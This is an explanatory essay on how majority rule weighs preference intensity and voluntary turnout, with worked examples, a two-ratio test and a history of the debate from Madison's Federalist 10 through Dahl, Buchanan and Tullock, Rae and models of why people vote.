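# Majority Rule, Intense Minorities and Voluntary Turnout

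## How the same vote count can be right or wrong

Majority rule is the most common way to choose between two options. The option with more votes wins, and every vote counts equally, no matter how much the voter cares. A majority that barely minds the result can therefore outvote a minority with much at stake, and the minority can lose more than the majority gains. But people can usually choose whether to vote, and voting takes some effort. Those who care little may not bother, so a minority that cares a lot can win. This sometimes corrects the fault in majority rule, but it can also let a minority win when its members care no more than anyone else and simply find it easier to vote.

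Economists describe each voter's stake as an intensity, written v, which is how much that voter gains if the preferred option wins instead of the other. The utilitarian choice is the option whose supporters have the larger total intensity, counting everyone equally. It is named after the moral theory that ranks outcomes by total well-being. The voting cost, written c, is the time, effort and money that casting a vote takes. *No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) includes the work of understanding the question, registering, travelling to a polling station and queueing. Online voting removes the journey, but voters have to manage security credentials and learn a system, so the cost never falls to zero. Voting is voluntary when people may stay home without penalty and compulsory when the state penalises abstention. Economists assume in their models that everyone votes when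 voting is compulsory.

### Six hundred against four hundred

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between A and B. 600 favour A with an intensity of 1 each, and 400 favour B with an intensity of 3 each. The totals are 600 for A and 1,200 for B, so B is the utilitarian choice. If everyone votes, A wins 600 to 400, and the group ends up 600 worse off than under B. If voting is voluntary, and 20% of A's supporters and 60% of B's turn out, B wins 240 to 120, which is the right result by the utilitarian standard.

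In the next example, turnout is the same but the reason for it is different. Everyone has an intensity of 1, so A is the utilitarian choice by 600 to 400. But A's supporters find voting harder, perhaps because they live farther from the polling station or work shifts that overlap with its opening hours. As before, 20% of them vote, compared with 60% of B's supporters. B wins 240 to 120, and this time the group loses 200.

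| | Unequal intensity | Unequal voting cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total intensity of A's 600 supporters | 600 (1 each) | 600 (1 each) |
| Total intensity of B's 400 supporters | 1,200 (3 each) | 400 (1 each) |
| Utilitarian choice | B | A |
| Result if everyone votes | A, 600 to 400: wrong | A, 600 to 400: right |
| Result with 20% and 60% turnout | B, 240 to 120: right | B, 240 to 120: wrong |

Both columns have counterparts in the literature. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) opens with an example in which 51% of people slightly favour one candidate and 49% strongly favour the other. Krishna and Morgan write that majority rule follows the median voter, while a utilitarian planner would follow the mean. *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) starts from a case close to the right-hand column. A has 60% support, but many of A's supporters know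 less about the issue or face geographic or social obstacles to voting, and B wins.

The tally is the same in both columns, so nobody could use it to tell them apart. Asking the non-voters which side they were on would not help, since the answer would be 600 to 400 both times. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, worked out how little an observer can learn from a vote, even if everyone votes and the observer already knows how well off people are under the present policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone is at 0.5 and 60% vote for a new policy, those 60% must expect to land between 0.5 and 1, and the other 40% between 0 and 0.5. Average welfare under the new policy could then be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. Manski proved that this range always contains the welfare level of the present policy, so the vote alone can never show which policy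 is better.

In Manski's setting everyone votes. Where voting is voluntary, abstention provides further evidence, which the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely trusted a good deal. In a 1977 passage that Manski quotes, Ely called democracy "a sort of applied utilitarianism", reasoning that people whose happiness depends less on an outcome are less likely to vote on it. His account fairly describes the left-hand column. To apply generally, it needs an argument that turnout follows intensity more closely than convenience, habit or duty, and whether turnout does so depends on why people vote.

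### The two-ratio test

The example generalises to any vote between two options. Let s be the minority's share of all eligible people, so that the majority's share is 1 − s. The minority's option is the utilitarian choice when

s × (minority's average intensity) > (1 − s) × (majority's average intensity).

Dividing both sides by s and by the majority's average intensity gives

intensity ratio > (1 − s)/s,

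where the intensity ratio is the minority's average intensity divided by the majority's. Votes work the same way. Each side's votes are its share of the people times its turnout rate, so the minority wins when

turnout ratio > (1 − s)/s,

where the turnout ratio is the minority's turnout rate divided by the majority's. Both ratios face the same threshold. With a 40% minority it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In the left-hand column the intensity ratio is 3 and the turnout ratio is 3, both above 1.5, and the right side wins. In the right-hand column the turnout ratio is still 3 but the intensity ratio is 1. Voluntary voting picks the wrong option whenever the two ratios fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

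The averages cover everyone on each side, including people who don't vote. A survey of voters alone would overstate the majority's intensity if only its keenest members had voted.

When everyone votes, the turnout ratio is 1, which is below the threshold for any minority, so the majority always wins. Compulsory voting therefore errs only when the intensity ratio is above the threshold. This cannot happen if all intensities are equal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the standard utilitarian defence of majority rule relies on this assumption of equal stakes. Switching from compulsory to voluntary voting changes the winner only if the turnout ratio is above the threshold, and the change is an improvement only if the intensity ratio is also above it.

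The turnout ratio does not have to match the intensity ratio exactly. If 20% of A's supporters and 31% of B's voted, B would win 124 to 120, and in the unequal-intensity case that result is as correct as 240 to 120. A close match matters more when the intensity ratio is near the threshold, because a small mismatch can then put the turnout ratio on the wrong side.

The threshold rises quickly as the minority shrinks. It is 1.04 for a minority of 49%, 3 for one of 25% and 9 for one of 10%. In Krishna and Morgan's extreme case, 10% of the people care at least nine times as much as the other 90%. In their model of large elections with voluntary and costly voting, the 10% turn out at a rate at least nine times as high, and win. This result depends on demanding conditions.

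There is also a limit to how much turnout can help a minority. Even if all 400 of B's supporters vote, B wins only if fewer than 400 of A's supporters do, which means fewer than 800 of the 1,000 people vote. In general, a minority of share s needs total turnout below 2s, so a 10% minority needs turnout below 20%. Meir collected typical turnout figures: 52–62% in US presidential elections, 30–80% in Swiss referendums, and 1–14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. At such rates, a 40% minority could win a national election. A 10% minority could not, but it could win a two-way vote with turnout as low as in participatory budgeting.

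Low turnout alone is not enough to produce an upset. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, modelled large elections in which people vote when the satisfaction of voting exceeds its cost. If neither the satisfaction nor the cost is related to which option people prefer, the voters are a representative sample of the population and the result is the same as at full turnout, however few people vote. They proved that without that condition, any population can produce any mix of voters.

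A representative turnout can still pick the wrong winner. If 30% of each side votes in the 600/400 example, A wins 180 to 120, as it would under full turnout, even when B's supporters care three times as much and B should win. Kaplow and Kominers also give this caution, since majority rule gives no weight to intensity. For the minority to win when it should, its supporters have to vote at a higher rate than the majority's. Turnout rates can be treated as voting weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), showed that majority voting selects the best option if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to that person's stake. Turnout of 20% and 60% gives A's supporters an average weight of 0.2 each and B's supporters 0.6, matching the one-to-three ratio of their intensities. In the unequal-cost case the weights are also 0.2 and 0.6, but no difference in stakes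 justifies them.

The minority can have a chance even when both sides face the same voting costs. Gersbach and colleagues give everybody an intensity of 1 and the same voting cost, and assume that some people always vote while the rest vote only if their vote seems likely enough to matter. When the cost is very low or high, the majority's option wins. At intermediate costs, there are also equilibria (where nobody would gain by changing only their own decision) in which the expected number of votes is the same for both options and each wins half the time. In those equilibria, the turnout ratio has risen to the threshold while the intensity ratio is still 1.

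Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin (2018), in *On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention*, place voters and two candidates on a line and measure how bad a result is by the winner's total distance from the voters. Suppose 49% of voters stand exactly where one candidate stands, and 51% stand just past the midpoint, slightly closer to the other. With full turnout the 51% win, and the total distance is almost three times what it would have been under the losing candidate. When people can abstain, a voter's chance of voting in the model is the difference between their distances to the two candidates divided by the sum of those distances, so the near-indifferent 51% almost all stay home and the better candidate wins.

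Under this abstention rule, the worst case for the candidate with the most expected votes falls from about 3 to 1.522. The remaining error is of the unequal-cost kind. The formula yields 1.522 when about 29% of voters stand exactly at one candidate's position and 71% stand well beyond the other candidate. Every voter is closer to their preferred candidate by the same amount, so intensities are equal. But the 71% are far from both candidates, so only about 41% of them vote. This produces a tie, and one more abstention among the 71% would elect the candidate preferred by the 29%.

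The test leaves out the effort of voting. In the example, voluntary voting also spares 640 people the trip, which is a benefit whoever wins. Gersbach and colleagues ignore this effort when judging results because, they argue, even in total it usually matters much less than the policy at issue.

### What the utilitarian benchmark assumes

Political thinkers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether the intensity of preferences should count at all. Anyone who counts it must accept that one person's gain and another's loss can be measured on a common scale. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) sets out the comparisons this requires. Gains and losses must be comparable between people, but levels of well-being need not be, because the sum depends only on how much each person's life would change, whether or not B's supporters are happier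 than A's to begin with.

This is still a strong assumption, and the example depends on it. B's supporters have an intensity of 3 because someone has judged that they stand to gain three times as much as A's supporters. If that judgement is too high by a factor of two, their true intensity is 1.5, both totals are 600, and neither option is better. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons between people have no meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether they can be defended depends on what welfare is. If it is a private feeling, comparisons are hard to defend. They are easier to defend if welfare consists in objective goods such as resources, or in the satisfaction of desires, where one could set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. In a vote between two options, that scale has to cover the rest of a person's life as well, because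 if it covered only the two options, everyone would have an intensity of exactly 1 and differences in intensity would disappear by definition.

Intensity here means how much a person has at stake, and strong feeling is imperfect evidence of it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle anyone to more power over it. The distinction matters for turnout because people decide whether to vote based on what they believe is at stake for them. A minority that overestimates what it stands to lose may turn out in large numbers, and its turnout ratio will then overstate its intensity ratio.

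A utilitarian sum also doesn't depend on who receives the gains. Three units for one person count the same as one unit each for three people, even if that person was already the best off. Blackorby and colleagues describe a wider family of principles that transform each person's well-being before adding it up, so that gains to the worse off can count for more. Using such a principle would change the intensity ratio and might change the verdict on a particular vote.

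Rights are a separate standard from welfare. Utilitarians value freedom for what it adds to well-being, whereas many democrats think some questions should never go to a vote, whatever the effect on total well-being. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), make protection from majorities part of their definition of liberal democracy. The economist Amartya Sen showed that rights and welfare can conflict, using an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Prude would most like nobody to read a certain racy novel, while Lewd would most like Prude to read it. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. If each decides what he himself reads, Lewd reads it and Prude does not, which both like less than Prude reading it alone. Someone who still thinks each should decide for himself is applying a standard other than welfare.

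An unfair procedure can also produce the outcome with the highest total welfare. Suppose that in the unequal-intensity case A's supporters stayed home because the polls were too far away, not because they were indifferent. B's victory would still be the utilitarian choice, but A's supporters would have good reason to complain about how B won.

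## Should intensity count? The argument from 1787 to 1969

### Madison and the minority that cannot win

In November 1787 James Madison published an essay on factions, now known as *Federalist 10*, in a New York newspaper to support the proposed American constitution. He defined a faction as any group, large or small, whose members share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community (reprinted in Center for the Study of the American Constitution, CSAC, *Federalist 10*, 2024).

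Madison thought a minority faction could obstruct the government and cause unrest, but that the majority could always defeat it "by regular vote" (Monticello's classroom extract, *The Federalist Number 10*, 2017). He saw a majority faction as the real danger, because popular government gives it the power to sacrifice the public good and other people's rights. His remedy was a large republic with elected representatives. He argued that a large country would have so many competing interests that a majority would rarely form around a bad one.

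Madison's argument about minorities assumes that a faction's share of the votes equals its share of the citizens, which is true only if both sides turn out at the same rate. If 80% of a faction's members vote and only 30% of everyone else does, a faction with 30% of the citizens wins by 24 votes to 21 for every hundred citizens. Theorists took up turnout much later, Anthony Downs in 1957 and Mancur Olson in 1965, when Olson wrote about why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

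Madison's minority faction is also different from an intense minority. By definition, a faction threatens other people's rights or the community's interests, so it ought to lose. In the 600/400 example, B's supporters threaten nobody's rights and their winning would raise total welfare, but they lose a regular vote with full turnout. Madison knew that people differ in how much they care. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson a month before the essay, he wrote that supporters of simple majority government imagine citizens with "precisely the same interests and the same feelings in every respect". If such citizens existed, he said, the majority would be the safest judge of the common good. The political scientists Kendall and Carey (1968) quote this letter in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*.

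### Tocqueville, Calhoun and Mill

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, wrote about the tyranny of the majority in the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835). He was mainly concerned with injustice: he held that no majority may break the rules of justice that bind all peoples, and he thought American majorities silenced dissenters by making outcasts of them. These complaints concern rights and would stand even if the majority gained more than its victims lost.

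In one of his examples, Tocqueville had seen no free Black voters at the polls one morning in Pennsylvania, although the law allowed them to vote, and he asked a man there why. The man first replied that they stayed away by choice, then admitted that they feared ill-treatment and that the magistrates were too weak to protect them from the majority's prejudice. John Hart Ely's reasoning that people who abstain tend to have less at stake would have been badly wrong about these abstainers.

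John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina who defended slavery, proposed to give minorities a veto. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he contrasted a numerical majority, which is a majority of the whole population, with a concurrent majority. A concurrent majority requires the consent of every major interest in the community, each deciding by a majority of its own members. Calhoun argued that if each interest could block the others, they would have to compromise.

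A veto protects a minority regardless of how much it cares. If both sides in the 600/400 example had a veto, the policy already in force would survive, whether B's supporters had an intensity of 3 or 1. Calhoun's scheme also would not have protected rights in general. It would have given a veto to slaveholders but not to the people they enslaved, who had far more at stake.

The utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted minorities to be heard. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he supported the lawyer Thomas Hare's system of proportional representation, which would give each minority a share of seats matching its share of voters. Mill accepted that the majority's representatives would still outvote the minority's. He also proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they would judge better, not because he thought they had more at stake.

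Mill discussed the effort of voting in a footnote about a plan to let people fill in their ballots at home. He opposed the plan for national elections. He argued that someone who doesn't care enough to go to the polls has no moral right to vote, because that vote would count for as much as one that expressed the convictions of a lifetime. He favored the plan for local elections to bodies that mainly handed out public money. Few people cared about these elections, and those who did were often after private advantage, so he wanted to make voting easy enough for everyone else to outvote them. Mill had seen that the effort of voting could screen out the indifferent or leave the decision to a self-interested few. He assumed that the first would happen in national elections and the second in local ones, without evidence on who stayed home.

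### May's theorem and what a ballot records

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May stated exactly what is special about majority rule. In his theorem each voter's preference between A and B is recorded as 1 for A, −1 for B or 0 for indifference. A voting rule takes the list of these numbers and returns A, B or a tie. May set four conditions:

- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible list.
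- Exchanging two voters' entries leaves the result unchanged (anonymity).
- If every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If A is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards A while nobody else moves, A wins (positive responsiveness).

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the number of voters on each side can matter. If the two sides are equal and every voter switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If indifferent voters then move to A one at a time, positive responsiveness means that the first breaks the tie in A's favour and each further one keeps A ahead. The same steps work for B.

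Intensity has no place in this proof because the ballot doesn't record it. A voter with an intensity of 1 and a voter with an intensity of 3 both enter as 1. But the theorem doesn't show that treating people equally requires ignoring intensity. Suppose each voter could enter any number, positive for A and negative for B, and A won if the total was positive and B if it was negative. Exchanging two voters' entries would not change the total, reversing every entry would reverse the result, and one voter moving towards A would break a tie in A's favour. Adding up intensities therefore meets the same four conditions. May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule when people can only say for, against or indifferent, but it gives no reason to limit them to those answers.

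Abstention makes the vote count even less informative. When voting is voluntary, someone who cares strongly but stays home has the same effect on the count as someone who is indifferent.

### Dahl's intensity problem

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, gave the question its modern name in the fourth chapter of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He restated it the next year in *A Rejoinder* (Dahl, 1957), a reply to a critic, asking whether anyone could construct a rule for social decisions that takes account of intensity, as when a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority passionately prefers another.

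Dahl compared cases that differ in how people divide and how strongly they feel. Disagreement is easiest to manage when most people hold moderate views, since most of them can accept the outcome. It is most dangerous when two camps of similar size hold strong and opposite views, as in Dahl's example of the American Civil War. Hill (2022) recounts in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that Dahl traced the war to intense, opposing preferences in the North and South about whether slavery should spread to the western lands. When a minority feels strongly and the majority is lukewarm, the danger of conflict is smaller, but the case for letting the majority win is also weaker.

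Dahl thought that probably nobody would want majority rule in every such case, but Henry Mayo, who published a textbook on democratic theory in 1960, did. Kendall and Carey quote his answer to whether a lukewarm bare majority should overrule a passionate minority almost as large: "In such artificial terms the answer is yes". Mayo believed the situation would hardly arise except with alienated or permanent minorities.

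Protecting intense minorities would require a rule that helps a minority when it is the more intense side and otherwise leaves the majority in charge. Dahl concluded that no such rule could realistically be written. According to Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, his reasons were that intensity is hard to observe, that it is hard to decide which votes set an intense minority against a less intense majority, and that the American constitution's rules had other purposes. According to the *Dahl* page on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, he considered the Senate and judicial review and found that neither solved the problem. The Senate gives every state two seats, which adds to the influence of people in small states whether or not they care more. Courts can strike down laws that violate the constitution, but a law can badly harm a minority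 without violating it.

A supermajority rule has the same weakness. Suppose B is the existing policy and a change to A needs two-thirds of the vote. If everyone votes, A's 600 supporters fall short and B survives. This is the right result if B's supporters have an intensity of 3 and the wrong one if they have an intensity of 1. If A is the existing policy, B's supporters need 667 votes, so the rule makes it harder for them to win even when they care three times as much.

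Dahl's conclusion holds for rules that use ordinary votes. It doesn't rule out ballots that collect more information from voters. Casella and Sanchez tested two such ballots, storable votes and quadratic voting, as possible answers to his problem.

Dahl thought that minorities in the United States owed their protection mainly to values that most citizens shared, and that active groups had a good chance of being heard because most people were not paying attention. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse 1982) describes Dahl's picture of government by "minorities", in which organised groups bargain while the majority remains apathetic, and competitive elections keep leaders responsive to many such groups. Uneven participation therefore did in practice some of what Dahl thought no constitutional rule could do.

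Krouse criticised Dahl for making a virtue of this apathy. Dahl read the evidence of the time as showing that inactive citizens were more authoritarian, so he feared that support for democratic norms would weaken if many more people took part. On that view, democracy survives partly because its most committed supporters are also the most active. The argument works only if the active people are on the right side, and Dahl's evidence for that concerned support for democratic norms. It was no reason to expect that the more active side in an ordinary dispute, such as one about taxes or tariffs, would have more at stake.

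### Kendall and Carey on keeping people willing to cooperate

Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Mr and Mrs Jones and Mrs Smith have mild preferences among playing bridge, seeing a film, listening to music and chatting. Mr Smith is tired, has listened to music all afternoon and wants very strongly just to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists find the case easy and think Mr Smith should have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

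Kendall and Carey reject the idea that a preference should win "just because" it is intense. They are concerned with what happens after the decision. If the others overrule Mr Smith, he will join in grudgingly or not at all. Similarly, they argue, a government that ignores intensity will be unstable and will get less cooperation from its citizens than it could have. They consider this a moral fault as well as a practical one, because a government with good aims would be undermining them.

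For this purpose, it is more useful to know how people will react to a decision than how strongly they say they feel. Kendall and Carey doubted that opinion polls could reveal this by asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly". They also doubted that elections could, because voters have trouble expressing even their own preferences through a vote, and asking them to predict how a result would affect other people's willingness to cooperate would overburden them. Legislators are better placed to find out. The two quote the writer James Burnham's account of how members of Congress learn what people need and want from letters, lunches, conversations with lobbyists and trips around the country. Kendall and Carey saw most citizens as uninvolved in any particular dispute and as a kind of jury that the supporters and opponents of a change have to persuade.

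They argue that a well-built political system can do no more than help each side anticipate correctly how the other will react. Surprisingly, they therefore give the American system an A+ for making the danger known before the Civil War. They quote Calhoun's last speech to the Senate in 1850, in which he warned that the dispute over slavery would end in disunion.

That grade shows how far their standard is from utilitarian welfare. It counted only the reactions of people with the power to break up the country. Enslaved people had the most at stake but no vote and no voice in Congress, so their interests counted only if someone else took them up. A test based on cooperation favours minorities that can make trouble and may give nothing to a weak minority with a great deal to lose.

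Kendall and Carey also argue that a man may long to abandon his family and still go home out of duty. They think it is a misuse of language to say that he must therefore prefer going home. If some people also vote out of duty, their turnout is poor evidence that they care about the result.

### Buchanan and Tullock on trading votes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a different solution in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter available as Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*, they observe that a man passionately opposed to a measure and a man slightly in favour of it have equal weight in a majority vote. Both could be better off if the first man offered the second something in return for his vote. In a legislature, the first man can offer his own vote on another bill, a practice Americans call logrolling.

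The table shows what three legislators, Ann, Ben and Carla, gain or lose if each of two bills passes. If a bill fails, all three get zero.

| | Road bill | Harbour bill | Both bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Ben | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Carla, if she loses little | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| **Total if Carla loses little** | **+3** | **+3** | **+6** |
| Carla, if she loses a lot | −6 | −6 | −12 |
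| **Total if Carla loses a lot** | **−2** | **−2** | **−4** |

Without a trade, each bill fails by two votes to one. But Ann can vote for the harbour in return for Ben's vote for the road. Both bills then pass, and Ann and Ben each gain 4. If Carla loses 1 on each bill, the trade raises total welfare by 6. Ann is an intense minority on the road bill, Ben is one on the harbour bill, and both get what they should. If Carla loses 6 on each bill, the trade lowers total welfare by 4. Ann and Ben make the trade in either case, because Carla's losses don't affect them.

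Buchanan and Tullock analysed this problem using the example of a township of 100 farmers. Each local road serves four or five of them, and everyone pays for repairs through taxes. If the farmers voted selfishly on one repair at a time, no road would be mended, since the other 95 or so would vote against it. With logrolling, each farmer trades votes with enough others to form a majority of 51. Those 51 pay only about half the cost, so they would approve $1,000 of repairs that were worth $600 to them and cost them $510. The other 49 farmers would pay $490 for roads they don't use. As every farmer makes such deals, the township ends up spending too much on roads.

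Vote trading can even leave everybody worse off. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) retell William Riker and Steven Brams's 1973 example of three legislators and six bills. Without trading, all six bills pass and each legislator gains 2. Two of them then swap votes and raise their gains to 4 each, while the third drops to −4. Two more swaps follow, each helping the pair who make it and hurting the legislator left out. In the end, all six bills fail and each legislator gains nothing. Casella and Macé conclude from the research since 1962 that vote trading improves on majority voting only under strong and usually special assumptions.

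Logrolling is also of little use in a referendum. There are too many voters to bargain with one another, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whether the other side kept a promise. Parties can do something similar by putting several policies into one programme, so that a voter who cares about one of them will accept the rest, but an intense minority has nothing to trade when the public votes on a single question.

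The choice of whether to vote remains. Buchanan and Tullock note that anyone who votes must care at least a little, but that many people vote in referendums more from duty than from any real interest in the issue. Even the slightest preference among these voters can decide the result. Campaigns that urge everyone to vote as a civic duty may therefore add many weak preferences to the count, each with the same weight as a strong one. This is a reason to worry about high turnout only if the people who would otherwise stay home are indifferent, which was not true of the Black citizens in Tocqueville's example.

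### Rae's case for majority rule

The political scientist Douglas Rae defended majority rule in his 1969 paper *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*. He imagined someone choosing a voting rule for a committee before knowing which proposals will come up. This person wants to lose as rarely as possible, where losing means that a proposal passes against their wishes or fails despite their support. Rae assumed that each member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others. Majority rule is the best choice under those conditions, and Michael Taylor gave a general proof in the same year.

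For example, in a committee of three whose members each favour half of all proposals, a member loses under majority rule only when both of the others disagree, which happens a quarter of the time. If a proposal needs all three votes, a member who opposes it always wins, but a member who favours it loses whenever at least one of the others opposes it, which happens three-quarters of the time. Members therefore lose three-eighths of the time overall. If a single vote is enough to pass a proposal, the figures for supporters and opponents are reversed, so the total is again three-eighths.

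Rae counted losses without weighing how bad each one was. Suppose that having an unwanted proposal pass is k times as bad as seeing a wanted one fail. Under majority rule, a member suffers each kind of loss one-eighth of the time, for an average harm of (k + 1)/8. Under unanimity, the only possible loss is a wanted proposal failing, and the average harm is 3/8. The two are equal when k is 2, so a member should prefer unanimity if k is greater than 2, for instance because an unwanted proposal could take away someone's home.

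Rae's conclusion holds even if stakes vary from one proposal to the next, as long as they are the same on average for supporters and opponents and are unrelated to how everyone else votes. In the companion chapter, available on Econlib as *The Structure of the Models*, Buchanan and Tullock had already granted that equal intensity is a reasonable assumption for measures that affect everybody in much the same way. But they thought such measures were the exception, and that government action normally markedly harms or benefits at least one identifiable group.

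Rae's other assumption, that everyone is equally likely to be on either side, fails for a group that is repeatedly outvoted. If the same 40% lose every vote, they cannot expect later wins to make up for their losses. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule conflicts with political equality, and that its defenders cannot account for the inequality that persistent minorities face. That complaint does not depend on the minority caring more, because even with equal intensities, a persistent minority may lose every vote under a rule that always picks the utilitarian choice.

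### Objections to weighing intensity

Economists in Buchanan and Tullock's day were wary of any argument that compared one person's intensity with another's. Buchanan and Tullock were too, and called the idea of measurable and comparable utility "anachronistic and sterile". But they also showed that the usual welfare argument for majority rule depends on such comparisons. In their example, 51 people would each gain $100 from a law and 49 would each lose $100. The law would bring a net gain of $200, and it would pass under majority rule but fail under a rule requiring 53%. This argument for majority rule assumes that $100 matters equally to everyone. People who reject all comparisons therefore can't say that the intense minority should win or that the majority's victory makes the group better off.

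Vote trading avoids the difficulty for those who take part, since each agrees to the deal. It doesn't help with Carla, whose loss has to be weighed against Ann's and Ben's gains. Another approach is the common 0-to-1 scale, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived from a set of axioms in 1999. Casella and Sanchez cite this result and add that people can easily defeat the method by misreporting.

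Misreporting is a serious problem for any scheme that asks people how much they care. Suppose the 1,000 voters in the 600/400 example rate their intensity from 1 to 10, and the option with the higher total wins. Everyone has a reason to answer 10, whatever they really feel. If they all do, A gets 6,000 points and B gets 4,000, so the majority wins again. Hill points out that people may not know their own intensity well enough to report it honestly.

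The best reply is to make people give something up when they claim to care strongly. Ann has to give up her vote on the harbour to get her way on the road, which she wouldn't do if she cared equally about both. Hill's theory relies on the same idea, since citizens show candidates how much they care by taking political action that requires some sacrifice. Going to the polls requires a sacrifice too, but turnout is a misleading signal of how much people care when one side finds it harder to vote.

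Even sincere strong feelings may not deserve weight, because some disagreements are about facts. If 400 people are certain that a bridge is about to collapse and 600 mildly doubt it, the strength of the 400's conviction does not affect whether the bridge is safe. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) separates wants from judgements and questions whether intensity is relevant to judgements at all. It also asks whether pressure groups, vote trading and ballots on which people assign points can be criticised for failing to tell the two apart. Mill would have had some sympathy with this concern, since he compared the voter to a juror, who has to reach a verdict whatever he would personally like.

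Fanatics present a further difficulty because their wants may be as strong as their beliefs. If a group badly wants to persecute its neighbours, adding up intensities seems to give that desire its full weight. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi replied in 1977 that the sum should exclude preferences based on malice, envy or sadism. Others would protect the neighbours with rights that no vote can override. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count what people stand to lose and ignore how strongly they feel about it. Each reply answers the objection in principle, but none can be applied to turnout. Fanatics are likely to vote, and a ballot cast out of hatred or a false belief counts as much as any other.

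The last objection is that one person, one vote expresses equal respect, and that giving some people more weight treats the rest as inferior. Buchanan and Tullock replied that political equality concerns people's standing and doesn't imply that they all have the same amount at stake in every decision. In one of their examples, the question is whether to execute a particular person, and nobody would claim that this matters equally to all the voters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and hold that equal respect calls for power in proportion to stakes. They regard equal votes as the special case for decisions in which everyone's stakes are roughly equal, and accept that major political elections may be such decisions. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that the proportional formula is open to serious objections, but propose another way of weighting votes, based on personal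 autonomy.

The practical problem with weighted votes is that someone has to set the weights. Mill would have given more votes to the educated, and an official who decided whose stakes were greatest would have a similar opportunity to favour some citizens over others. Voluntary voting avoids this problem by giving everyone one vote and letting each person decide whether the issue is worth the effort of casting it. But voluntary voting respects people equally only if they can all vote with similar ease. When Tocqueville visited Pennsylvania, free Black men had the same right to vote as their white neighbours but could not safely use it.

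## Why anyone votes: models of turnout since 1957

Whether turnout follows intensity depends on how people decide to vote. Economists and political scientists began to model that decision in the 1950s.

### The calculus of voting

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, assumed that each citizen votes for whichever of two parties he expects to leave him better off, and abstains if he sees no difference. Nobody can work out everything two parties would do, so Downs added a threshold. A citizen who would be only slightly better off under one party may not notice, and then he acts as if he were indifferent. At this stage of the model, abstention is good evidence that a citizen has little at stake.

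Abstention is much weaker evidence of indifference when voting takes time and effort. A vote affects the result only if it makes or breaks a tie, which almost never happens among millions of voters. Even someone with a great deal at stake can therefore expect to gain almost nothing by voting. Downs suggested that people vote partly to keep democracy from collapsing, but this explanation has the same problem, since one person's abstention won't bring democracy down.

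Downs had excluded most other motives from the start. In the introduction to *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, he describes a man who prefers party A but votes for party B because his wife has a tantrum whenever he doesn't. The man's choice may be sensible, but Downs counts it as irrational because its purpose is not to choose a government.

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook brought one such motive back in. In their formula, which Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, take as their starting point, a person votes if

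pB + D > C.

- p is the chance that this one vote changes who wins.
- B is the voter's intensity, v.
- D is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty by voting, whoever wins.
- C is the voting cost, c.

If a coin toss settles ties, p is half the pivotal probability, because a pivotal vote raises the preferred option's chance of winning by one half, either from zero to one half by making a tie or from one half to one by breaking one.

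In the 600/400 example, let one unit of intensity be worth $1,000. Each of A's 600 supporters gains $1,000 if A wins, and each of B's 400 supporters gains $3,000 if B wins. Suppose p is one in 1,000 for everyone, and voting costs between $0 and $5, spread evenly among each side's supporters. Without any sense of duty, voting is worth $1 to A's supporters and $3 to B's, so it is worth the cost for 20% of A's supporters and 60% of B's. The turnout ratio is 3, the same as the intensity ratio. The table shows what happens when everyone also feels some duty to vote.

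| Chance p | Duty D | Turnout of A's supporters | Turnout of B's supporters | Votes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0 | 20% | 60% | B wins, 240 to 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | 60% | 100% | B wins, 400 to 360 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 | 80% | 100% | A wins, 480 to 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3 | 60.02% | 60.06% | A wins, 360 to 240 |

A moderate sense of duty cuts B's lead from 120 votes to 40, and a stronger one makes A win. In the last row, which is closer to a national election, B's supporters care three times as much, but their turnout is only 0.04 percentage points higher, which is too small a difference for anyone to detect their intensity.

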